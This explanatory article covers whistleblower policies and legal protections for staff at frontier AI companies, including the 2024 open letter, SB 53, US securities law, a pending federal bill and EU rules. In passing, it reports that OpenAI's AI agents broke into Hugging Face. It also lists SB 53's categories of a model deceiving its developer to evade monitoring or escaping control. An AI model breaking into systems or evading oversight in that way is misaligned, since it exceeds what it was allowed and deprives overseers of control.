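# Whistleblower policies and non-retaliation commitments at frontier AI companies

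## Why AI companies adopted whistleblower policies

A whistleblower policy is a company's written rules on how people may report wrongdoing or danger and how the company will protect those who do. It normally includes a non-retaliation commitment, a promise not to punish someone for reporting a concern. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the first of the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, to publish its policy, in October 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a partial policy in December 2025.

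Much of the pressure for whistleblower policies came from the companies' own staff. In 2024, a group of current and former employees publicly argued that they knew of dangers outsiders could not see, and that neither the law nor their contracts left them free to speak about them.

### Reporting, disagreeing and disclosing

Internal whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to those inside the organisation whose job is to deal with it, such as a compliance department, a lawyer or a board committee. Employees may also report through an integrity line, a hotline or web form that accepts anonymous reports and usually runs on an outside vendor's platform.

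Most arguments at work are not whistleblowing. A researcher who says in a launch meeting that a model needs two more weeks of testing, and is overruled, has disagreed with a decision. If she later learns that somebody skipped testing the company's own rules required, and she tells the compliance team, she has blown the whistle. OpenAI (2024) made this distinction in its first published policy, under which reports of alleged misconduct went to staff who investigate, while complaints about strategy, research plans or launches went back to the teams in charge of those subjects.

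The line is hard to draw in AI safety, because a serious worry about a model often looks like a complaint about a launch. OpenAI (2026) addressed this in its revised policy by giving safety concerns their own category, which doesn't require that a rule was broken. It also reminded staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

A disclosure to a regulator or the press differs from an internal report mainly in who controls what happens next. The company decides how to handle an internal report and who hears about it. A regulator decides for itself whether to pursue what it receives, and a news story can't be taken back once it is published. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to public authorities without telling the company first, but it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct.

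Whistleblowers tend to try official channels before going public. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 Transformer article, a reporter who covered Edward Snowden's disclosures says that almost all the whistleblowers he worked with had tried an official channel and failed before they went to the media or legislators. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, cites similar evidence from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) states that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two percentages describe different groups, and most retaliation would fall on people who reported internally first anyway,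 since most whistleblowers do. The gap between the figures therefore hints at an added risk in reporting internally but doesn't measure it.

### What outsiders cannot see

The argument for these channels is that employees can see evidence that outsiders can't. AI companies test their models and use them internally before releasing them, so a danger may appear months before the public gets access. Many of the safeguards are also voluntary, and as Transformer argued, whistleblowers are probably the only way for the public or even regulators to learn whether a company is applying its own safety standards or protecting its systems from theft.

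Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In July, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods) broke into the software company Hugging Face. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, pointed out that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch co-leads AIWI and is a party to the debate, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that disclosure had been slower than the company would have liked.

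Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, slightly overstated the case in concluding that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Hugging Face disclosed an attack before OpenAI did, but it could do so because the attack had reached its own machines. A skipped safety test or a dangerous ability found in an internal trial leaves no such evidence outside the company. Outside evaluators can help uncover such incidents, and OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. But they needed OpenAI's consent to see the evidence, whereas an employee has already seen it.

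### Retaliation, at-will employment and promises

Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone because they reported a concern, ranging from exclusion from meetings to dismissal. The hard part is establishing the reason for the treatment. At the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the stated reasons a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had repeatedly broken rules on handling sensitive information, and a research leader wrote to staff: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

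Nobody outside the company can tell from this which account is right. Even if Balesni and Korbak's account is right, it is unclear whether a whistleblower policy would help them, because they say they lost their jobs for contact with evaluators, not for reporting through an official channel.

At-will employment makes it harder to establish why an employee was dismissed. Under this rule, the default in the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Most of OpenAI's staff are employed at will, according to Transformer. In his complaint, Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. An at-will employer generally does not have to explain further, so an employee who suspects retaliation has to infer the motive from timing, messages and the treatment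 of colleagues.

A dismissed employee's options depend on whether a statute forbids the dismissal or only the company's own policy does. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they expressly provide for them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies routinely include at-will disclaimers. If an engineer reports securities fraud to the SEC and her employer fires her for it, she can rely on the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal statute that forbids such retaliation, whatever the company's handbook contains. If she is instead fired for telling her compliance team that the company released a model without tests it had publicly promised but no law required, the company has broken its promise not to retaliate, but a court may have nothing to enforce.

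### The open letter of June 2024

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down in response to press coverage.

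*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), published on 4 June 2024, turned the grievance into a general demand on the industry. Kokotajlo was one of thirteen signatories, of whom eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name. All four who then worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and the only named signatory then working at either company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

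The signatories reasoned as follows. AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. Their duties to share it with governments are weak, and they have none towards civil society. They also have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and yet confidentiality agreements allow those employees to complain only to the companies that may be at fault. The signatories therefore asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

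1. The company will neither enter into nor enforce any agreement that prohibits "disparagement" or criticism of it for risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for risk-related criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit", meaning shares or similar interests that a person has already earned.
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" by which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators, and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
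3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism" and allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation of that kind, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests have appropriate protection.
4. The company will not retaliate when current or former employees "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous process of the kind described in principle 2, once one exists. Until then, employees should keep their freedom to report to the public.

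The wording of these demands matters when judging a company's policy against them. Principle 2 joins the recipients with "and", so a hotline that ends inside the company meets only part of it. "Verifiably" means that the reporter can check that she is anonymous, rather than having to trust the operator's assurance. Principle 1 protects vested equity but does not mention unvested equity, the shares that depend on staying employed, which may matter just as much to a current employee. The letter does not define "risk-related", and its list of risks ranges from deeper inequality to human extinction.

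Principle 4 goes furthest, since it would protect someone who makes confidential material public. According to Transformer, executives fear this would let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The signatories responded that employees should raise concerns through the company's anonymous process first, if it has created an adequate one. This only partly meets the objection, because the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is "adequate" or has "failed". An employee and her employer would probably disagree on both.

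The signatories wrote that they were asking companies for promises because existing legal protections for whistleblowers "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. They imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, believed this endangered the public, and warned a government body beforehand. They think it unclear whether the law would have protected that person. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Federal law protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. A federal bill to close the gap, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI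 Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Specialists told Transformer, however, that existing laws, such as those on financial reporting, may cover more AI workers than the workers themselves believe, provided they can frame their concerns to fit those laws. That will often be hard for someone who fears that a lawful product is dangerous.

OpenAI answered the letter the same day. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, the company said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* reported that OpenAI also mentioned regular question sessions with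 the board and office hours with its leadership, and said the hotline was open to contractors as well as employees.

OpenAI (2026) later said it had introduced the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before both the dispute over exit agreements and the letter. The hotline provided an anonymous way to reach the company, as principle 2 asked. The principle also called for a route to regulators and to an independent body, but OpenAI offered neither in its reported reply, and it did not address the demand about confidential information. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

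### From a hotline to published rules

Pressure on OpenAI continued in July 2024, when whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied this. That month, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, also wrote to Altman about the clauses that tied vested equity to silence. In October, OpenAI published its three-page Raising Concerns Policy. Given this history, Transformer questioned how much of the document was public relations. The timing is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the hotline central to the policy existed before the scandal.

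Companies also have selfish reasons to want internal reporting channels. Karl Koch of AIWI has argued that a good internal system brings problems to management before they become crises, and that employees who know of an internal option may try it before going to a regulator or journalist. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade AI companies to publish their policies. One company, which Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

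Anthropic published its whistleblower policy in December 2025. The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. AIWI called Anthropic the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. No scandal appears to have prompted the publication, but regulatory pressure may have. Less than three months earlier, California had enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires an anonymous internal channel. However, Anthropic had supported the bill, and the whistleblowing duties that AIWI lists from it do not include publishing the policy.

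OpenAI's revision of 12 January 2026 shows the law's influence more plainly. In it, OpenAI tells staff that they may report any failure by the company to comply with SB 53 to the California Attorney General. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version, but OpenAI said its rewrite was already under way by then.

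## What the law already protects

Whistleblower statutes protect people from retaliation only for certain reports, called protected disclosures. The statute must list both the report's subject and its recipient, and the person reporting must have good enough reason to believe the report is true. Some statutes also limit who may report. An employee who fails one of these tests may have no claim, even if the danger she described was serious.

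### Which companies and employees SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September, put two sets of rules on AI developers. It added transparency duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, to the state's Business and Professions Code, and whistleblower protections to its Labor Code. The protections cover staff who report, among other things, a breach of the transparency duties.

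SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The protection against retaliation applies at every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting process. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is a minimum because it relies on what outsiders know about training runs, and it goes out of date as companies train bigger models.

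A covered employee is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
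- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI points out that information-security staff work to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but thinks the question may end up in court. Until the question is settled, employees in borderline roles can't be sure before they report whether they are covered.

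SB 53 does not cover contractors, although LawAI thinks some who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue that they are employees. It also leaves out the staff of outside evaluators such as METR, who test models before release and may see the same evidence as employees.

### What a covered employee may report, and to whom

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken its transparency duties.

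California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that is already public in much the same form. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

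LawAI lists some odd exclusions: a risk of 49 deaths, a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size that a human directed. The numbers are also hard to estimate for a technology whose failures are new. But the employee needs only a reasonable belief, and the danger need not involve a breach of the law, unlike under California's general whistleblower statute.

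Reports of transparency breaches may prove more useful in practice. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. So if a large developer skips tests it promised in its framework, it has broken California law, and an employee who reports this is protected by law and not only by the company's promise not to retaliate.

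The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee making the report, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The list includes the employee's manager but not journalists, and it may exclude a compliance officer who is neither the employee's superior nor responsible for incident risk.

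A protected report may still lead to no action. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and from 1 January 2027 must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

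### The anonymous channel and notice to staff

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting these dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not expressly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing.

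An employee can use this channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a danger or violation, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to have a retaliation claim. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly grounded worry may therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no protection from retaliation under SB 53.

Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a notice at work, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote staff. Alternatively, it can send all covered employees a written notice once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

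### Proving retaliation under SB 53, and what a winner gets

SB 53's main protections are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. Read literally, the section's opening forbids a developer to adopt a rule, policy or contract that retaliates against a covered employee, but does not mention a one-off dismissal. The rest of the section sets out how to prove a prohibited action against an employee, which makes sense only if individual acts count too. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally.

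The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in how the developer treated her, though it need not have been the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. This eases the problem that at-will employment creates, because an employer that gave no reason for a dismissal will have to prove one in court.

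A whistleblower's most valuable remedy may be a temporary injunction, because it can provide relief quickly. A court can issue one once she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider how the case might discourage her colleagues from using their rights. The injunction stays in force during an appeal. The developer can still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

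Lawyers disagree about whether employees can claim damages under California's law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), covered employees may claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for lacking compensatory damages, punitive damages and a proper limitation period, and predicted litigation over what relief is available. Section 1107.1 names only legal fees and injunctions, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, so a claim for damages probably has to rest on one of those.

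The act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to transparency failures, such as not publishing a required document or not following the company's own framework. It does not cover retaliation, so it does not fill this gap. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected far more people than the final law does. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported in December 2025 that they covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, limited the protections to employees with responsibility for incident risk. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of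 the changes. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft, objected to the narrower protections.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended limiting the protections to the narrower class. He argued that if more people were protected, more would use the protections unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI adds that people who work on critical incidents are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

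The trade-secret argument is weaker than it looks, because covering product engineers under SB 53 would not have given them a right to talk to newspapers. The law protects reports to managers and government authorities, and it keeps reports to the state out of public records. The argument about expertise is stronger, but the law's reasonable-cause requirement already screens out ill-informed reports. It also doesn't explain why an engineer who has good evidence should lose protection because of her job description.

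As enacted, SB 53 protects a report of danger from a foreseeable risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. The Public Press therefore overstated its case when it claimed that the law generally leaves people unprotected until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list helps determine who is a covered employee and does not limit what a covered employee may report.

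### California's general statute

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code still protects employees outside the covered class, whatever their industry. It forbids retaliation against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation (California Legislature, *2024 California Code*, 2024). She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The protection applies even if reporting is part of her job, which matters to safety researchers whose work is finding problems.

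SB 53 expressly preserves employees' existing right to report violations of the law. A software engineer with no safety duties can therefore report that her company misled the public about its framework or failed to report an incident, but she has no equivalent right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Section 1102.5 is broader than SB 53 in other ways. It protects employees whose employer suspects they have reported or may report a violation, and those who refuse to take part in one. It also bars retaliation against an employee because a relative blew the whistle. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, a particular worry in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 already covers relatives when the report concerns a violation of law, but the criticism holds for reports of dangers that break no law.

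Section 1102.5 has two drawbacks for people at AI companies. First, it does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company may argue that evidence about an unreleased model is a trade secret. SB 53's own protection has no such exception. Second, the civil penalty for retaliation, paid to the employee, is at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, so the cost of a lawsuit is a more serious deterrent.

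### Federal securities law

The best-known federal protections for corporate whistleblowers cover reports of fraud. They cover a safety concern only if it is also a financial one, for example because the company misled investors about a model's dangers.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud, including those who report it to a supervisor. Its whistleblower section also covers employees of those companies' subsidiaries and contractors, but this took years to become clear. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the section's original sponsors complained that the Department of Labor was reading it narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010,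 and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that it protects contractors' employees. Someone at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, can therefore claim Sarbanes-Oxley protection more easily than someone at a privately held developer.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money, including double back pay, but has a stricter condition. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act's protection against retaliation does not extend to people who report only internally, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. An employee who tells her manager about securities fraud and is fired before she can tell the SEC has no Dodd-Frank claim. Most whistleblowers try internal channels first, so they lack Dodd-Frank's protection when they first report.

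SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. Gitau and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule with a restrictive contract even if it deterred no employee. The SEC has repeatedly enforced the rule against confidentiality terms, which were also the subject of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI. But the rule protects only communication with one agency about one subject, so it does not cover an agreement that keeps a researcher from warning a biosecurity official.

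Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. According to Gitau and colleagues, the provision would not cover a report to Congress, and few whistleblowing cases meet its conditions.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to fill the gap in federal protection. Restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from approaching the federal government, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

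As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that one of these had occurred. Recipients would include regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to investigate or act.

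A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under its "substantial and specific danger" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would therefore cover far more AI risks than SB 53 does.

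Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". The statute for federal employees has no such requirement. The phrase would make whistleblowers prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. This is their most persuasive proposal, because the phrase would cause the most trouble for responsible employees who report a danger before anyone else in the company has had time to respond.

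They would widen the bill in several ways:

- It should cover violations of state AI laws, so that someone who reports a breach of SB 53 has federal protection too.
- It should protect people who refuse unlawful orders or help a colleague to report.
- It should protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would bring in outside evaluators.
- It should make clear that back pay includes equity, since court rulings on unvested shares are unsettled.
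- It should treat the withdrawal of a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation.
- It should forbid companies to discourage reports through contracts, on the model of Rule 21F-17.

They also propose a presumption of retaliation, taken from a California law, when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of the worker's report. Court orders would keep people in their jobs while a case continues. Companies that retaliate would face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and individuals could go to prison.

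Their most ambitious proposal would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They concede that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. This proposal is also the most likely to revive the companies' fears about trade secrets, so it would be an awkward addition to a bill that already has bipartisan support.

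The bill is not law. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered their best chance of a vote. In late September, according to The Legal 500, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November midterms. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again under new leadership.

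### Other states, and the risk of federal displacement

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 in many ways, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that New York will rely on its existing whistleblower statute to protect AI employees. This may protect them better than SB 53 does, because the statute covers reasonably held concerns about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that it also extends to contractors and to significant harm to even one person.

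Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but such laws don't always include whistleblower rules, and New York's doesn't. An employee in Illinois should therefore check both the state's AI law and its general whistleblower statute before relying on either.

A federal law could undo some of these protections. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who criticised the draft, says it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and he expects it to nullify most of the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that displaces state law.

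Such a bill could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers. If it struck down SB 53's transparency duties, employees would have no violations of them to report and would keep only the right to report catastrophic dangers. President Trump has also ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, but the order itself does not repeal them. Grassley's bill contains no clause overriding state law.

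### The European Union

Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general whistleblower law, protects a much wider group than any of the American statutes. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people working for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. Member states must write these rules into national law.

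An employer with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The reporter may instead go straight to a public authority, which normally has the same deadlines but may take six months to give feedback in justified cases. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time of the report.

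Her burden of proof is lighter than in California because she doesn't need to show that her report was a contributing factor. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds.

The directive also protects some public disclosures. A person may go public if she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may go public without reporting first if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation, or that such a report has little prospect of success. The last condition could cover cases where evidence might disappear or the authority might be colluding with the wrongdoer.

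These protections apply to breaches of EU law in listed fields, so their value to AI staff depends on the AI Act. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, wrote that from August 2026 people whose contracts come under EU law would have enforceable protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The European AI Office had opened an online reporting tool by January 2026, so people could report such breaches before they could count on this protection.

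A dangerous launch is also more likely to be illegal in Europe than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An employee who thinks her company has not done so can report it as a breach of the law, while an American colleague with the same concern may not be able to point to a law the company has broken.

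Companies may also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. Signatories agree to maintain channels for raising concerns, tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year, and make the policy readily available, for example by publishing it on a website. They also promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation includes dismissal, legal action and negative evaluations.

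This promise covers dangers as well as breaches of law, and it is not limited to employees. But it covers information meant for authorities, so a conversation with a manager appears to fall outside it. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against a signatory, but a dismissed employee would still have to bring her own claim under national law.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who has protection | Subject of the report | Recipient | Remedy |
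|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical-incident risk | Catastrophic danger, or breach of SB 53's transparency duties | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague with power to investigate | Injunction and legal fees; damages disputed |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violation of law or regulation | Government agency, superior, or colleague with power to investigate | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
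| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Shareholder fraud | Federal agency, Congress or supervisor | Relief to make the employee whole |
| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapse, federal violation, or failure to respond to a substantial danger | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, supervisor, or colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
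| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Workers, contractors, applicants, relatives and others | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Employer or authority; the public under conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| EU Code of Practice | Anyone with information from work for a signatory | Systemic risk | Competent authorities | None of its own for the individual |

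### A lawful launch, reported only to a manager

Suppose a researcher at a large frontier developer in San Francisco believes that next week's launch is dangerous but doesn't know of any law it breaks. She tells only her manager. A month later, the company fires her.

Dodd-Frank does not protect her, because she reported no securities violation and never contacted the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply because she reported no fraud, and California's general whistleblower statute does not apply because she reported no violation of the law. The EU directive does not cover her Californian contract. SB 53 might protect her, because it covers reports to her manager, and she did not need to contact the authorities as well. Whether it does depends on her job and on the kind of danger she described.

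If she tests models for biological risk, and her results suggest that this one would give expert-level help with a weapon that could kill hundreds of people, she has a good claim. If she instead studies how people use chatbots, and fears that the model will feed users' delusions and drive some of them to suicide, she would probably have no protection, even if she expected more than 50 deaths. Those deaths would happen one at a time, and would not result from any of the three kinds of conduct on SB 53's list. A product engineer who saw the biological results and took them to the same manager would probably not be protected either, unless the engineer's own job included some responsibility for incident risk.

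However, if either of them has reason to think the launch breaks the company's published framework, for instance because a promised safeguard isn't ready, the report concerns a violation of law. The general statute protects every employee who makes such a report. A worried employee therefore has good reason to read the framework before she talks to her manager.

Grassley's bill would help the chatbot researcher and the product engineer, since it has no casualty threshold and does not limit protection to certain jobs. But the bill requires a failure to respond, and the company had not yet had time to respond when they spoke up, so both would have to argue that deciding to launch was itself the failure.

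Even a researcher with the strongest claim must prove that she made a report and that it contributed to her dismissal before the burden of proof shifts to the company. If she made the report aloud and only to her manager, her case may depend on what the manager is willing to confirm.

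## Which companies have a policy and where it is written

An employee usually has to read several documents to learn what her company has promised. The whistleblower policy explains how to report a concern, but other documents determine whether anyone broke a rule and what she risks by speaking about it.

### The documents to collect

She needs four:

- The whistleblower policy, which lists the reporting channels and contains the non-retaliation commitment.
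- The frontier safety policy, the company's published document on how it handles severe risks from its models. It sets out the tests and safeguards the company has promised.
- The code of conduct or staff handbook, which covers ordinary misconduct such as fraud and harassment. It often has its own reporting channels and its own ban on retaliation.
- The employment and exit contracts, which contain the terms on confidentiality, criticism of the company and equity.

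These documents differ in legal weight. Courts enforce contracts, but often not whistleblower policies or handbooks. California's Attorney General can enforce a safety policy if a large developer publishes it as its framework under SB 53.

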